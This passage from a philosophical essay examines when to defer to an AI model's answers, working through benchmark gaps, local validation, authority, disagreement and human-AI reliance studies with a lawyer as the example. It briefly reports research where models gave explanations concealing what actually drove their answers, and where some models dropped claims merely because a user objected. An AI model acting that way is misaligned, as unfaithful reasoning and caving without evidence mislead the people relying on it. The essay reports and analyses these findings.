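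The range also ignores chance. If the benchmark had 500 questions, only 100 of them were hard, and a model that got 70 of those right could have a true rate of anywhere from about 60% to 78%. Allowing for this in both types widens the range for his questions to roughly 62–90%. It is also an average over everything he asks. If his lease question is a hard one, the relevant figure is 70%, and if it belongs to the untested type, the benchmark sets no limit at all. (Choosing the types raises the reference class problem again.)

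The formula works only if the model is as accurate on each type of question in use as it was in the test. This assumption failed badly in Bean and colleagues' study. The models and the participants faced the same ten scenarios, so the mix was the same and reweighting would have predicted no gap. One could count "a scenario described by a member of the public" as a separate type of question, but a benchmark made of exam questions contains none of these. All of the use would then be untested, and the formula would give a range from 0% to 100%.

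### What the gap does to the colleague's reasons

Lange gives several reasons to withhold or reconsider deference to an AI system, including that the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system, and that there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors. These two reasons affect the colleague's justification in different ways.

Suppose he learns that another firm tested the model on 100 yes-or-no questions about ending leases and it got only 35 right. That is evidence that the model is wrong about his lease. If it answers that the client can leave early, and he knows nothing else about the matter, he should think the client probably can't. The test result is a rebutting defeater, like the second forecaster's sample of voters.

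Now suppose he learns only that the benchmark had no questions about leases. This is an undercutting defeater, meaning that it removes a reason to believe the model's answer without giving him a reason to believe the opposite. He should trust the model on leases as much as he would have if he had never heard of the benchmark.

Faults in a benchmark don't show that the models with high scores on it are bad. In SWE-bench Verified, overly strict tests make a model look worse than it is, while contamination makes it look better, so OpenAI's audits mainly show that the scores are unreliable. It would also be a mistake to keep using the 90% because nobody has shown that the model is bad at leases, since nobody has shown that it is good at them either.

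When a question has more than two possible answers, a source that is usually wrong can still be evidence for the answer it gives. On a yes-or-no question, it would be evidence for the other answer. Bean and colleagues' participants chose among five courses of action and were right 43% of the time, more than twice the rate expected from random guessing. A stranger who heard one of their choices would have some reason to favour it, though not enough to be confident.

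The study is direct evidence of poor results when members of the public use one of the three models to assess symptoms, but for someone using a 2026 model, it is mostly a reason to be less confident that high exam scores predict success in conversation.

An undercutting defeater can be partial. Suppose the colleague would have expected the model to be right on 60% of lease questions if he hadn't seen the score, and he thinks there is a probability q that the score of 90% applies to leases as well. Then his estimate should be

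q × 0.90 + (1 − q) × 0.60

This gives 75% if q is one half and 66% if q is one fifth. METR's study suggests a moderate q for programming, since failing the tests was informative even though passing them often wasn't enough. Bean and colleagues' results suggest a much lower q for medical advice to the public.

The score can often still help him choose between two models, because if both were tested in the same way, their performance may drop by about the same amount in real use. But this isn't guaranteed. Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming a relevant condition by itself, yet it mentioned one most often in conversations with participants. That reversal could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that the best model on the test is also the best in use.

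### Human credentials also differ from practice

Someone might object that this standard is unfair to models, since we trust lawyers and doctors even though their exams also differ from their work. A new lawyer has passed written exams with no client in the room, on questions that someone else had tidied up. A medical licensing exam consists largely of multiple-choice questions.

The objection is right that a gap alone doesn't make a score worthless. If it did, hardly any qualification would count. It is also right that people should face the same test before anyone blames a model for failing it. In METR's study, maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had accepted earlier, and without that comparison the models would have looked worse than they were. The control group in Bean and colleagues' study was also wrong about the best action more than half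 the time.

But an exam is only part of the reason for trusting a professional. Trainee doctors see patients under supervision, and senior lawyers read new lawyers' letters. Clients complain, and professional bodies can take away a licence. These all provide evidence about how professionals do their work, collected after the exam or alongside it.

An exam result also means more for a person than for a model, because someone who has learned enough medicine to pass has nearly always talked to patients and can tell when their answers are incomplete. A model can pass without that skill, especially if its training text included past exam questions.

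*MentalHospital* (2026) somewhat supports this. It compared 12 language models with 14 medical trainees and 8 experts in simulated psychiatric consultations. On five objective measures of clinical competence, the trainees scored on average 27 percentage points higher than the best model built for medicine, and the experts 37 points higher. But the best of the models got higher ratings than the experts for expressing empathy and for the suitability of their treatment plans, though lower ratings for conducting the interview.

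These consultations were simulated, and Bean and colleagues found simulations to be a poor guide to real users. A better test of the objection would compare people and models with equal exam scores on the same real cases. If the people did no better, the exam should count as much for a model as for a person. Until such a test is done, the colleague has good reason to give a model's exam score less weight than a human graduate's, because he knows much less about what other abilities accompany the model's score.

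### Testing the model in its real use

The colleague's firm could test the model on its own cases, which researchers call local validation, instead of arguing about how far a benchmark score carries over. Suppose the firm picks 100 real questions at random from the past few months, has its lawyers put them to the model in the usual way, and pays independent specialists to decide which answers were right. If the model gets 80 right, a standard 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on such questions runs from about 71% to 87%.

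| Cases | Right | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 61–91% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. But the firm may learn more from 100 of its own cases than from a benchmark of 10,000 questions. Its cases already reflect its mix of questions, its lawyers' habits and its software, so it doesn't need to correct for these separately. The firm must pick the cases at random, though, or they will be skewed like a file of memorable blunders.

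The specialists should also judge the cases without knowing which answer came from the model, as METR's maintainers did, since a fluent argument could sway them. The test should cover what the lawyers did with the answers, too. If the model gets 80 of 100 right but the lawyers misread 10 of those, the clients receive good advice in only 70 cases, unless the lawyers also catch some of the model's mistakes.

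In their framework *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google (2026) also call for evidence of this general kind. They want trustworthy AI agents to have demonstrable competence, among other verifiable properties. Lange thinks few current systems meet his standard for deference, which includes sustained accuracy in the domain and continuing checks on reliability. He thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close, if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors can question unusual results.

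Once the firm has results of its own, the benchmark score can still serve as the broad rate in partial pooling, with the local cases as the narrow class. Suppose the firm gives the published 90% as much weight as 20 local cases. If the model gets 8 of the first 10 local cases right, the pooled estimate is 26/30, or 87%. If it gets 80 of the first 100 right, the estimate is 98/120, or 82%.

Some cases may be impossible to score. If the specialists can settle only 60 of the 100, and the model was right on 48 of those, it got 80% of the settled cases right. Its accuracy on all 100 could be anything from 48%, if it got the other 40 wrong, to 88%, if it got them all right. The firm can report 80% for the whole set only if it has some reason to think the model does equally well on the unsettled cases.

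## Is a good record enough to make a model a peer or an authority?

Suppose the firm tests the model on contract questions too. It randomly picks 400 past questions about unusual clauses, puts them to both the model and the lawyer, and has specialists judge the answers without knowing who gave them. The model gets 90% right and the lawyer 80%. Few records will be sounder or more relevant. Is this record enough to make the model her peer, or even an authority for her? Or would the model also have to understand contract law, give reasons, or be accountable for its mistakes?

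Whether a good record makes a model a peer depends mostly on the definition of "peer". A record can show that a model is a peer in Elga's sense, and on these figures the model is better than a peer. Kelly and Elgin also require qualities such as thoughtfulness or the same training, which a count of right answers can't show. Philosophers argue more about authority, because an authority is supposed to be something one has good reason to believe.

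### Authority without beliefs

On the standard view, an authority knows or understands much more about a subject than a novice does. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) sets out an argument from this view: language models can't be authorities because knowledge and understanding require beliefs or similar mental states, and language models have none.

The philosopher Rico Hauswald discussed this argument in a 2025 article that Mizrahi criticises. Hauswald noticed several similarities between how people depend on models and how novices depend on human authorities. He saw three ways to respond: deny that models are authorities, accept that they have beliefs, or, as he chose to do, change the standard view.

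According to the passage that Mizrahi quotes, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as strong enough signs that certain claims are true to justify believing them. The outputs can justify belief if they are reliably related to whether the claims are true. Past successes are not enough to show this, since a lucky guesser has them too. The relation has to hold for new questions and be strong enough to support the attitude one adopts. A model that is right 60% of the time might justify leaning towards its answer but not believing it outright.

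Lange also favours an account of authority that doesn't require beliefs. He adopts a definition by the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which has several conditions:

- The source is in a much better position than the user, on a particular subject, at a particular time and for a particular goal.
- The source is able and prepared to help the user reach that goal, and is able to because of its better position.
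- The user correctly believes this.

A record is evidence for the first condition, but only for the version of the model that the firm tested. The record also has to match the lawyer's goal. If she wants to understand the law on these clauses, the model's 90% doesn't show that it can help her. "Prepared" is an odd word for a model, though it presumably rules out one that refuses legal questions. A model that answers them might count as prepared to help even if it has no wishes of its own.

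Whether a model is an authority under this definition depends on the user. The model could be an authority for the lawyer's client but not for a specialist who gets 95% right. Lange contrasts authority with expertise, which requires being better than most people in the community.

Lange finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject accounts of authority that require an authority to have beliefs. But someone who accepts such an account could reply that people are mistaken to treat models as authorities, just as some people are mistaken to treat horoscopes that way. Lange's better argument is that some systems make fewer diagnostic errors than human experts, because horoscopes have no comparable record.

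### Reliability without seeing inside

Another view that favours models is computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed in 2018 for computer simulations. Nobody can follow every step of a large simulation, so scientists can't justify its results by checking the calculation themselves. Durán and Formanek draw on reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They list four kinds of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

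- tests that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
- robustness, meaning that the results don't depend too much on one particular set of assumptions
- a history of successes and failures
- the judgment of experts in the field

So the track record is only one of the four. The others are harder to apply to a language model, because no equation determines whether a clause is enforceable. But the lawyer could test robustness by rewording her question or swapping the parties' names, and specialists could read the model's arguments.

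Durán and Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI in 2021. They argued that doctors can be justified in believing the results of a reliable system that nobody can see inside, but that this isn't enough to justify acting on them. A doctor may be right to believe a system's prognosis and still have to work out what would be best for the patient. Computational reliabilism also doesn't require the system to be an authority. Someone could accept it as an account of when to believe the results while thinking of the system as a piece of equipment.

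The philosopher Duede argues that past success alone cannot justify believing that a deep-learning model is reliable, whether that success is deep learning's record across science or the particular model's record on data outside its training set. Language models are one kind of deep-learning model.

Duede's claim seems too strong for the firm's test. If the lawyer's clause is like a random draw from the same pool as the 400 questions, she can estimate the model's chance of being right without knowing how it works, just as a pollster can estimate a vote without knowing why people vote as they do. Doctors also relied on aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. The claim is much more plausible if her clause might not belong to that pool, because she then needs some idea of why the model has succeeded to judge whether it will again.

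### Does authority require understanding?

*Experts or Authorities?*, by Andrea Ferrario, Alberto Termine and Alessandro Facchini, argues that AI systems can't be experts, however accurate their predictions. The argument uses virtue epistemology, which judges beliefs by the intellectual abilities behind them. For example, an archer who aims badly but hits the target because of a gust of wind has succeeded, though not through skill. The paper holds that an expert needs a relation to understanding that AI systems lack, and intellectual abilities that they don't display. According to *New Publication*, a notice announcing the article from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, AI can hold only weak authority, and only in certain contexts.

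Luck can't explain 360 right answers out of 400, so the model isn't like the archer. But a source can succeed consistently without understanding anything. A clerk who knows no law could memorise the specialists' answers to ten thousand questions about clauses. He would do very well on those questions, but if the lawyer asked whether shortening the ban from five years to three would matter, he would have no idea.

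Understanding therefore matters to what she should believe, because it affects how well a source answers when the question changes. The firm can test this by altering the facts in some of its questions and having specialists answer the new versions. If the model does equally well on those, it differs from the clerk in the way that matters most to her. Virtue epistemologists might still deny that the model understands contract law, but that would give her little reason to trust its answers less.

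*Experts or Authorities?* also suggests that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their thinking, the two form a hybrid agent that can be both an expert and an authority. On this view, the client should ask whether to trust the lawyer and the model as a unit. This view makes sense in an office where lawyers know what to tell the model and how to check its answers.

But a hybrid can do worse than the model alone. In Bean and colleagues' medical experiment, members of the public using the models did far worse than the models by themselves. So the firm would have to score the lawyer and the model together to find out whether the lawyer uses it successfully.

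### Does authority require concern for truth or accountability?

Mizrahi gives two arguments against treating language models as authorities. One is that if they are "bullshit machines", they don't deserve the respect due to an authority. Philosophers usually take the term "bullshit" from Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech that is produced with no concern for whether it is true. Hauswald's reply, in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, is titled *Why Shouldn't There be Reliable "Bullshit Machines"?*

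I think the question in that title is the right one. A railway employee who doesn't care whether anyone catches a train can still read the correct times off a screen. Indifference to truth is a bad sign in a person because it usually leads to errors, especially when guessing is easier than finding out. If such indifference made the model careless about contract clauses, its errors should have shown up in the firm's test.

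Indifference might still matter on questions outside the test. A careful lawyer who reaches the limits of her knowledge will often look something up or admit she doesn't know, while a model may answer as fluently as ever. The firm could check this by including questions that the specialists consider unanswerable from the facts given and counting how often the model flags them.

Mizrahi also argues that language models shouldn't have the status of authorities if they can neither take responsibility for their outputs nor be held to account for them. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, describes a related and widely accepted view that scientists who depend on work they can't check need to trust each other, not just rely on each other. On that view, trust is possible only between agents who can be accountable for what they do. Peters (2024),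 in *Living with Uncertainty*, replies to Koskinen that people can trust science that uses AI even if the AI isn't fully transparent.

*The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) makes the stronger claim that a machine's "assertions" can justify believing or doing something only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This is hard to accept if it covers every way of learning from a machine. Suppose a hiker finds a thermometer in an abandoned hut, and it agrees with her own for several days. Hers then breaks, and the one from the hut reads 4°C. Nobody is responsible for that thermometer any more, but its reading is still a good reason to think it's cold. If the claim doesn't apply here because a thermometer doesn't assert anything, then the lawyer can also treat the model's answer as a reading instead of an assertion, and she still has a reason to believe it.

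Löschke (2025) argues in *Credible LLMs* for judging language models by their credibility instead of their trustworthiness. That standard fits the lawyer's immediate question of whether the clause is enforceable, but she may still want an adviser who can be held responsible if the answer is wrong.

### A model as an instrument

Duede observes that scientists often use deep learning much as they use an instrument, to learn something they didn't know before. An instrument such as a thermometer can be useful without being wise. If a model is an instrument, the lawyer can believe its answers without deciding whether it understands contract law.

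The comparison has limits, though. Engineers know why a thermometer works, so they can say in what temperature range it is accurate and why its readings are wrong in direct sunlight. Nobody can say nearly as confidently which legal questions a model will answer accurately. A model can also give a page of argument for its answer and respond to objections, which a thermometer can't do.

These differences don't force us to choose between treating a model as an instrument and treating it as an expert. Majszak and Sartori defend the comparison between AI and human experts against a 2026 critique by Boisseau, and they suggest that an AI system could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. The lawyer could treat the model's final answer as an instrument reading and assess its argument for herself.

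### Do a model's reasons make it an adviser?

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey thinks we should treat even human experts as advisers, whose opinions are evidence to weigh with everything else we know, as jurors do when each side in a trial calls its own expert. Reliability is only one of the things that make someone a good adviser. Good advisers also explain their reasons, answer questions and help people understand the issue.

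Lackey argues that this makes experts easier to identify on controversial subjects. You can tell which of two experts explains the issue more clearly and takes your concerns more seriously, even if you don't know which one is right. She gives the example of a hospital ethics consultant, who helps patients and doctors think through a difficult choice without having to know the correct answer.

A language model appears to meet many of these conditions. It can explain a precedent in several ways and answer follow-up questions for as long as the lawyer likes. But if a source can be good at explaining and bad at getting things right, a lawyer who picks the adviser with the best manner could easily pick the less accurate one. In *MentalHospital*, for example, the best models beat human experts on empathy but not on clinical competence.

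Lackey's paper also includes Goldman's distinction between primary and secondary questions. Primary questions are the ones people mainly want answered, such as whether the clause is enforceable. Secondary questions concern the evidence and arguments, such as which cases bear on the clause and what other lawyers have made of them. The lawyer can check many of the model's secondary claims by looking up each case to see whether it exists and whether the judge's holding matches the model's description. If the claims hold up, the model could be a valuable guide to the arguments even if she cannot check its conclusions.

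Good reasons can also make the conclusion more likely to be right, but how much more depends on how often the model gives good-looking reasons for wrong answers. Suppose the lawyer would expect the model to be right 80% of the time before reading its reasons. In past cases, she found its reasons sound for 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If she now finds its reasons sound, the probability that it is right is

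(0.8 × 0.9) / (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 86%

If she finds them unsound, the probability falls to

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 50%

If the model were equally persuasive when wrong, sound-looking reasons would leave her confidence at 80%. So a model that writes better is not always a better adviser, because better prose might make only its wrong answers more convincing. She could test the model's replies to challenges in the same way, by objecting to some answers she knows are right and some she knows are wrong. If it backs down equally often in both cases, then its backing down is not evidence that an answer is wrong.

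The reasons a model gives may not be what led to its answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample questions whose correct option was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Those models are long out of date, and the problem affects only some uses of a model's reasons. A sound argument from a real precedent is just as good whether or not it led to the model's answer. But if the lawyer wants to predict how the model will answer about a slightly different clause, an explanation that doesn't match how it reached its answer could mislead her.

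Her client has a harder time, because he can't judge legal arguments at all. Lackey replies to this objection that a novice can still have plenty of evidence that an expert is reliable, even without evidence about the question itself. The client can then give the expert's opinion so much weight that he is almost certain to accept it. The model's reasons add little for him, so its track record has to justify nearly all of his confidence.

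### What depends on the model's status?

Suppose a box lights up green for "enforceable" and red for "unenforceable". It gives no reasons, and nobody knows what is inside. The firm tests it on the same 400 questions, and it gets the same ones right as the model. When the box disagrees with the lawyer, how likely is it to be right?

If its errors are independent of hers, the probability is about 69%, the same as for the model. The calculation uses only the two success rates and the independence of the errors. It doesn't include a term for understanding or accountability. The lawyer can also take a red or green light as a reason to suspect that she misread a case. But some of the other things she might want from an adviser do depend on more than its record:

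| What the lawyer wants | Is a reliable instrument enough? |
|---|---|
| To know how likely the clause is to be enforceable | Yes |
| To find out whether she may have made a mistake | Yes |
| To understand why the clause is enforceable | No, she needs reasons that she can follow and check |
| To defend the answer as her own professional opinion | No, she must be able to respond to challenges |
| To have someone answer for a mistake | No, a person or organisation must accept responsibility |

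Lackey illustrates the requirement about professional opinions with an example. Matilda, a cancer specialist, is away when a patient's test results arrive. Her very competent colleague Nancy reviews them and has time to tell her only the diagnosis. Matilda then tells the patient that he has pancreatic cancer. Lackey accepts that Matilda may know this from Nancy's word, but thinks she shouldn't flatly assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer his questions about the diagnosis.

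The lawyer would be in Matilda's position if she simply forwarded the model's answer to her client. He might ask what would happen if he sold part of his business first, and she wouldn't know how that affected the reasoning. She could be fully justified in believing the answer and still not be ready to give it as her own advice. She could tell him that the clause is enforceable according to a model with a good record on such clauses, but that she hasn't yet worked out why.

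Accountability can change what the client should do without changing how likely the clause is to be enforceable. Suppose he would gain £100,000 by buying parts elsewhere if the clause is unenforceable, but would lose £200,000 in damages if it is enforceable. If he cares only about expected money, he should buy elsewhere when the probability that the clause is unenforceable is above two thirds. If the law firm promises to cover half of any damages, he would lose only £100,000, so he should buy elsewhere when the probability is above one half. If the probability is 60% with or without the promise, he should buy elsewhere only if the firm makes it.

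However, a promise to pay for mistakes can also be evidence. If the firm makes that promise only when its specialists have reviewed the model's answer and agree with it, the client can infer from the promise that they agree. Accountability can also improve people's success rate if they check their work more carefully when they have to pay for mistakes. But if the firm already had to pay for mistakes when it built up its record, its success rate includes that improvement, and the client should not count it again.

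## How much weight should the model's answer get when it conflicts with one's own?

In the firm's test, the model was right on 90% of the questions about unusual clauses and the lawyer on 80%. If their errors are independent, only the model is right on 18% of questions and only the lawyer is right on 8%, so the model is right in about 69% of their disagreements.

That figure depends heavily on how accurate the model is on questions like hers, and accuracy in use can be well below a test score. If the model is right on only 75% of them, the probability that it is right about her clause is

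(0.75 × 0.2) / (0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8) = 43%

and she should favour her own answer. If she thinks 90% and 75% are equally likely, she can use the average, 82.5%, which gives 54%. At that point the model's record hardly helps her choose.

### Shared errors and private evidence

The lawyer and the model may make some of the same mistakes, for example if both learned from the same textbooks. If x is the share of questions that both get wrong, then when the two disagree, the model is right with probability (0.2 − x) / (0.3 − 2x).

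| Both wrong | They disagree | Model right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 5% | 20% | 75% | 94% |
| 8% | 14% | 86% | 91% |

Errors that the model shares with the person consulting it make their agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right, but when they disagree, shared errors make whoever has the better record more likely to be right. The model makes fewer mistakes than she does, so once we set aside the shared ones, it has very few left that she would have avoided. If the model were right only 75% of the time, less often than she is, shared errors would favour her instead, and if the two were equally accurate, they would favour neither.

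The lawyer may also have evidence the model lacks. Suppose that after forming her opinion, she finds an email in which the supplier admits it added the clause only to frighten off competitors. She thinks such an email is three times as likely if the clause is unenforceable as if it is enforceable. The odds were 9 to 4 in favour of the model's answer and are now 9 to 12, so the probability that the model is right falls from 69% to 43%. But the factor of three is her own estimate, and she has no track record for such estimates. She also can't adjust the odds for evidence she already used to form her opinion, because her 80% record reflects how well she uses such evidence.

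She could show the model the email and ask again, but she should be careful how she does it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged the answers of 14 models with stock phrases that contained no new evidence, such as "That's completely false". The models kept their original claim in 65% of replies, softened it in 18% and dropped it in 15%. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8% of replies, while a small DeepSeek model did so in 40%. An apology did not mean that the model had changed its claim, since 59% of the replies that contained one kept the original.

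The classification of replies doesn't record whether the original answers were right, so it can't show how often the models should have backed down. But if a model sometimes drops a claim just because a user objects, the lawyer could talk it out of a correct answer and think the dispute was settled. She should note its first answer and give it the email in a new conversation, without revealing which side she is on.

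### Should the model's answer replace her reasons?

Preemption is the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Joseph Raz developed it for legal and political authority, and Linda Zagzebski extended it to belief. Grundmann and Constantin have also defended a form of it.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. If the lawyer always adopts the model's answer, she will be right on 90% of questions. If she always keeps her own, she will be right on 80%, and if she sides with herself in a random half of their disagreements, she will be right on 85%. So if an authority is more reliable than you, giving weight to your own reasons seems only to lower your accuracy.

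This is correct if she can't tell which disputes she is likely to win. But suppose she feels sure about half of the questions and is right on 95% of those and 65% of the rest. If the model is right on 90% of both kinds, she can keep her own answer when she feels sure and adopt the model's when she doesn't. She will then be right on 92.5% of all questions, which is better than the model alone.

But this policy helps only if she is more accurate than the model on the questions she feels sure about. Those may just be the easy ones. If the model is right on 98% of them and 82% of the others, the same policy gives her 88.5% accuracy, and she would do better to adopt the model's answer every time.

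Even when preemption leads her to the best answer, it can leave her with the wrong confidence. If she ignored her own opinion, she would be 90% confident in every answer the model gave. But if her errors and the model's are independent, she should be 97% confident when she and the model agree and 69% when they disagree. That difference could decide whether she pays for a specialist's opinion. Her client can only guess at the law. If his guesses are right half the time, the model is right 90% of the time whether or not he agrees with it, so preemption gives him the right confidence.

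Lange discusses several standard objections to preemption and thinks they apply with more force to AI:

- An authority may not have considered a reason that a non-expert has. People who are impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already taken account of everything they know.
- Preemption can keep people in a corrupt community by making it hard to question the authorities they have learned to trust. Human authorities may give themselves away by being incoherent or hesitant, but he thinks AI systems lack such clear signs of failure.
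- People who give up their own reasons for an unexplained output have nothing to put in their place.

The objection about unexplained outputs is much stronger against an image classifier that only prints "malignant" than against a language model that gives pages of argument. Language models also show some signs of failure, such as citing a case that doesn't exist. But the lawyer has to take the objection about missing reasons seriously, because the model may not have the email that she has.

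### Could the lawyer apply Lange's conditions?

Lange prefers a total evidence view. Besides domain mismatch and signs of unreliability, which the colleague had to consider with his benchmark score, Lange gives two conditions for withholding or reconsidering deference:

- **Conflicting authority:** a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- **Novel evidence:** the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

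When no condition holds, the user defers, as under preemption, but has to keep thinking about the question to notice the exceptions. Lange considers this an advantage, because experts who only pass on a system's answers may lose the skill to challenge them.

The lawyer can apply these conditions only in part without knowing the correct answer. She can look for a domain mismatch by finding out which questions the firm tested, though she has to judge whether her clause is similar enough to them. Signs of unreliability are harder to find without scored answers. She would notice contradictions and invented cases, but not a legal mistake that the model makes consistently.

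She can easily see that another source disagrees, but she can't tell whether it is about as reliable unless it has a track record of its own. If other models count as authorities, she could probably find one that disagrees about almost any hard question by asking enough of them. If none disagrees, they may all be making the same mistake.

Novel evidence is the easiest condition for the lawyer to check, since she knows what she has read and what she gave the model. It is also easy to abuse, more so than the other conditions, because anyone who dislikes an answer can think of something the model didn't mention. So she needs to know how well she weighs such evidence. The firm could record each time a lawyer overrides the model for this reason, and check who was right when the answer later becomes known. On yes-or-no questions, overriding improves accuracy if the lawyers are right more than half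 the time when they do it.

### How well do people combine their judgment with a model's?

On the total evidence view, people should weigh a model's answer against their own reasons, so it matters how well they do this in practice. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the person or the system alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations.

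People working with an AI system did better than either alone when the people were better than the system, but worse than the system alone when the system was better. In one experiment, the system detected fake hotel reviews with 73% accuracy and people with 55%. Together they reached 69%, so the people would have done better to accept all of the system's answers. When the task was to classify images of birds, the system also got 73%, but people got 81% alone and 90% with the system. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the system. Showing people explanations or the system's confidence made no significant difference on average.

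Those systems are now old, but newer studies have found the same problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a later trial on managing patients' care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI gave either the first or the second opinion. Both arrangements helped the doctors, but neither gave them a clear advantage over the AI alone.

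In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians in dermatology 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from a system called CORA, along with its sources. They rated whether the sources supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

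The published counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, so the physicians would have done better still if they had adopted every answer. In 219 cases, either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both:

| Did the physician think a source supported CORA's answer? | Cases | CORA right | Physician right after the chance to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 144 | 121 | 101 |
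| No | 75 | 50 | 40 |
| Total | 219 | 171 | 141 |

CORA was right in 84% of these disputes when a source seemed to support its answer and in 67% when none did, so the sources were a useful clue. But even without apparent support, adopting CORA's answer would have been the better policy. Apparent support also misled the physicians, who kept their correct answer in only 8 of the 23 cases where CORA was wrong but a source seemed to support it.

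This favours preemption only if CORA would be as accurate in a clinic. Chanda and colleagues also tested a version built on Llama 4 on open-ended questions from recent case reports, and it got 62.2% right. The different format makes the two scores hard to compare, but a physician who adopted every answer from a system with that accuracy could easily do worse than they would alone.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. Given only the overall advice, they followed 67.8% of the correct advice and 56.2% of the wrong advice. When the researchers added explanations and a breakdown of the advice, these figures rose to 77.4% and 64.6%. Participants became more willing to follow the advice but hardly any better at telling whether it was right. Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have scored by always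 following it.

People can beat the model when they can check its reasoning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. They got 48.5% right when they saw only its answers, but 72.5% when they also saw explanations written by a language model. A likely reason for the gain is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare the explanation with the text. Participants still corrected fewer than half of the model's mistakes.

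*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied a legal task closer to the lawyer's work. A default judgment is a ruling against a defendant who has not responded to a claim, and reviewers check whether a case meets the requirements for one. Reviewers with AI assistance generally did better than reviewers alone or the AI alone. They caught most of the AI's wrong recommendations but accepted some.

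The lawyer's clause falls between these cases. She can check whether a precedent says what the model claims, but not whether a court would extend it to her contract. If the model's argument depends on a precedent it has misread, she has a good reason to override its answer. If she just finds the argument unconvincing, the physicians' results suggest she should give the model's better record more weight than she will be inclined to.

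### Kelly on the original evidence

Kelly thinks the right response to disagreement depends on what the evidence supports, as well as on who believes what and how reliable they are. Suppose two peers have the same evidence for a claim, and one gives it a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. On the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. But if the evidence supports 0.2, it seems wrong that the person who judged it correctly should move as far as the one who didn't.

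Two peers can also err in the same direction. If they give a claim probabilities of 0.7 and 0.9 when their evidence supports only 0.3, splitting the difference moves them both to 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that 0.8 could become reasonable just because two people who had misjudged the evidence learned each other's opinions.

Kelly still thinks people should take disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who has found a sound proof, but whose colleagues each examine it independently and reject it. She should become less confident, because she can't be certain that she reasoned correctly. Kelly therefore thinks that both the original evidence and other people's opinions count. He calls this the Total Evidence View, but he is writing about peers, whereas Lange's view concerns authorities. As more independent peers respond, their opinions count for more and can eventually outweigh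 everything else. It would take many more AI models to reach that point, since models share many of their mistakes.

If the lawyer had found a statute that expressly banned clauses like hers, she could reasonably keep her answer despite the model's 90% record. But she has only a few cases that partly resemble hers, so the record should count for more. Her reading of those cases differs from the model's, and she might feel just as confident if she had misread them. Kelly accepts that good and bad reasoning can feel the same but denies that they justify a belief equally well. He may be right, but that doesn't help her find out whether she is the one who has reasoned badly.

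*More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin, 2025) defends conciliationism with a principle called Independence. Under this principle, your reasons for dismissing a peer's opinion must not depend on the reasoning in dispute. A critic might object that this makes people too timid. If a colleague who is normally your peer on common historical knowledge denied that the Black Death happened, surely you could dismiss the denial because you know that it did.

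Justin replies that the principle rules out only some of your evidence. You may not appeal to the common knowledge on which the two of you are peers, but you may appeal to a detailed article you have just read. Similarly, the lawyer may discount the model's answer because of the supplier's email, but not because her reading of the published cases shows the model must be wrong. Justin admits that it is often unclear which evidence is independent. The problem is worse with a model, because the lawyer usually can't tell what it has already read.

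### Elgin on accepting what one may not believe

Elgin thinks the debate should be about what people ought to accept, not what they ought to believe, because they can choose only what they accept. Accepting a claim roughly means being willing to use it as a premise in reasoning or as a basis for action in an inquiry. The lawyer could think her clause is probably enforceable but accept that it is unenforceable while she builds the best case for that answer.

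Elgin argues that a community may benefit when competent people keep their positions despite disagreement. If Jack, the palaeontologist in her example, stopped accepting any claim that his peers dispute, he would have few premises left to work with. If all his colleagues did the same, research would suffer. So when the evidence is equivocal, it may be better for each side to develop and test its own position. Similarly, if every lawyer gave up an argument as soon as a popular model rejected it, courts might never hear some arguments that would have won.

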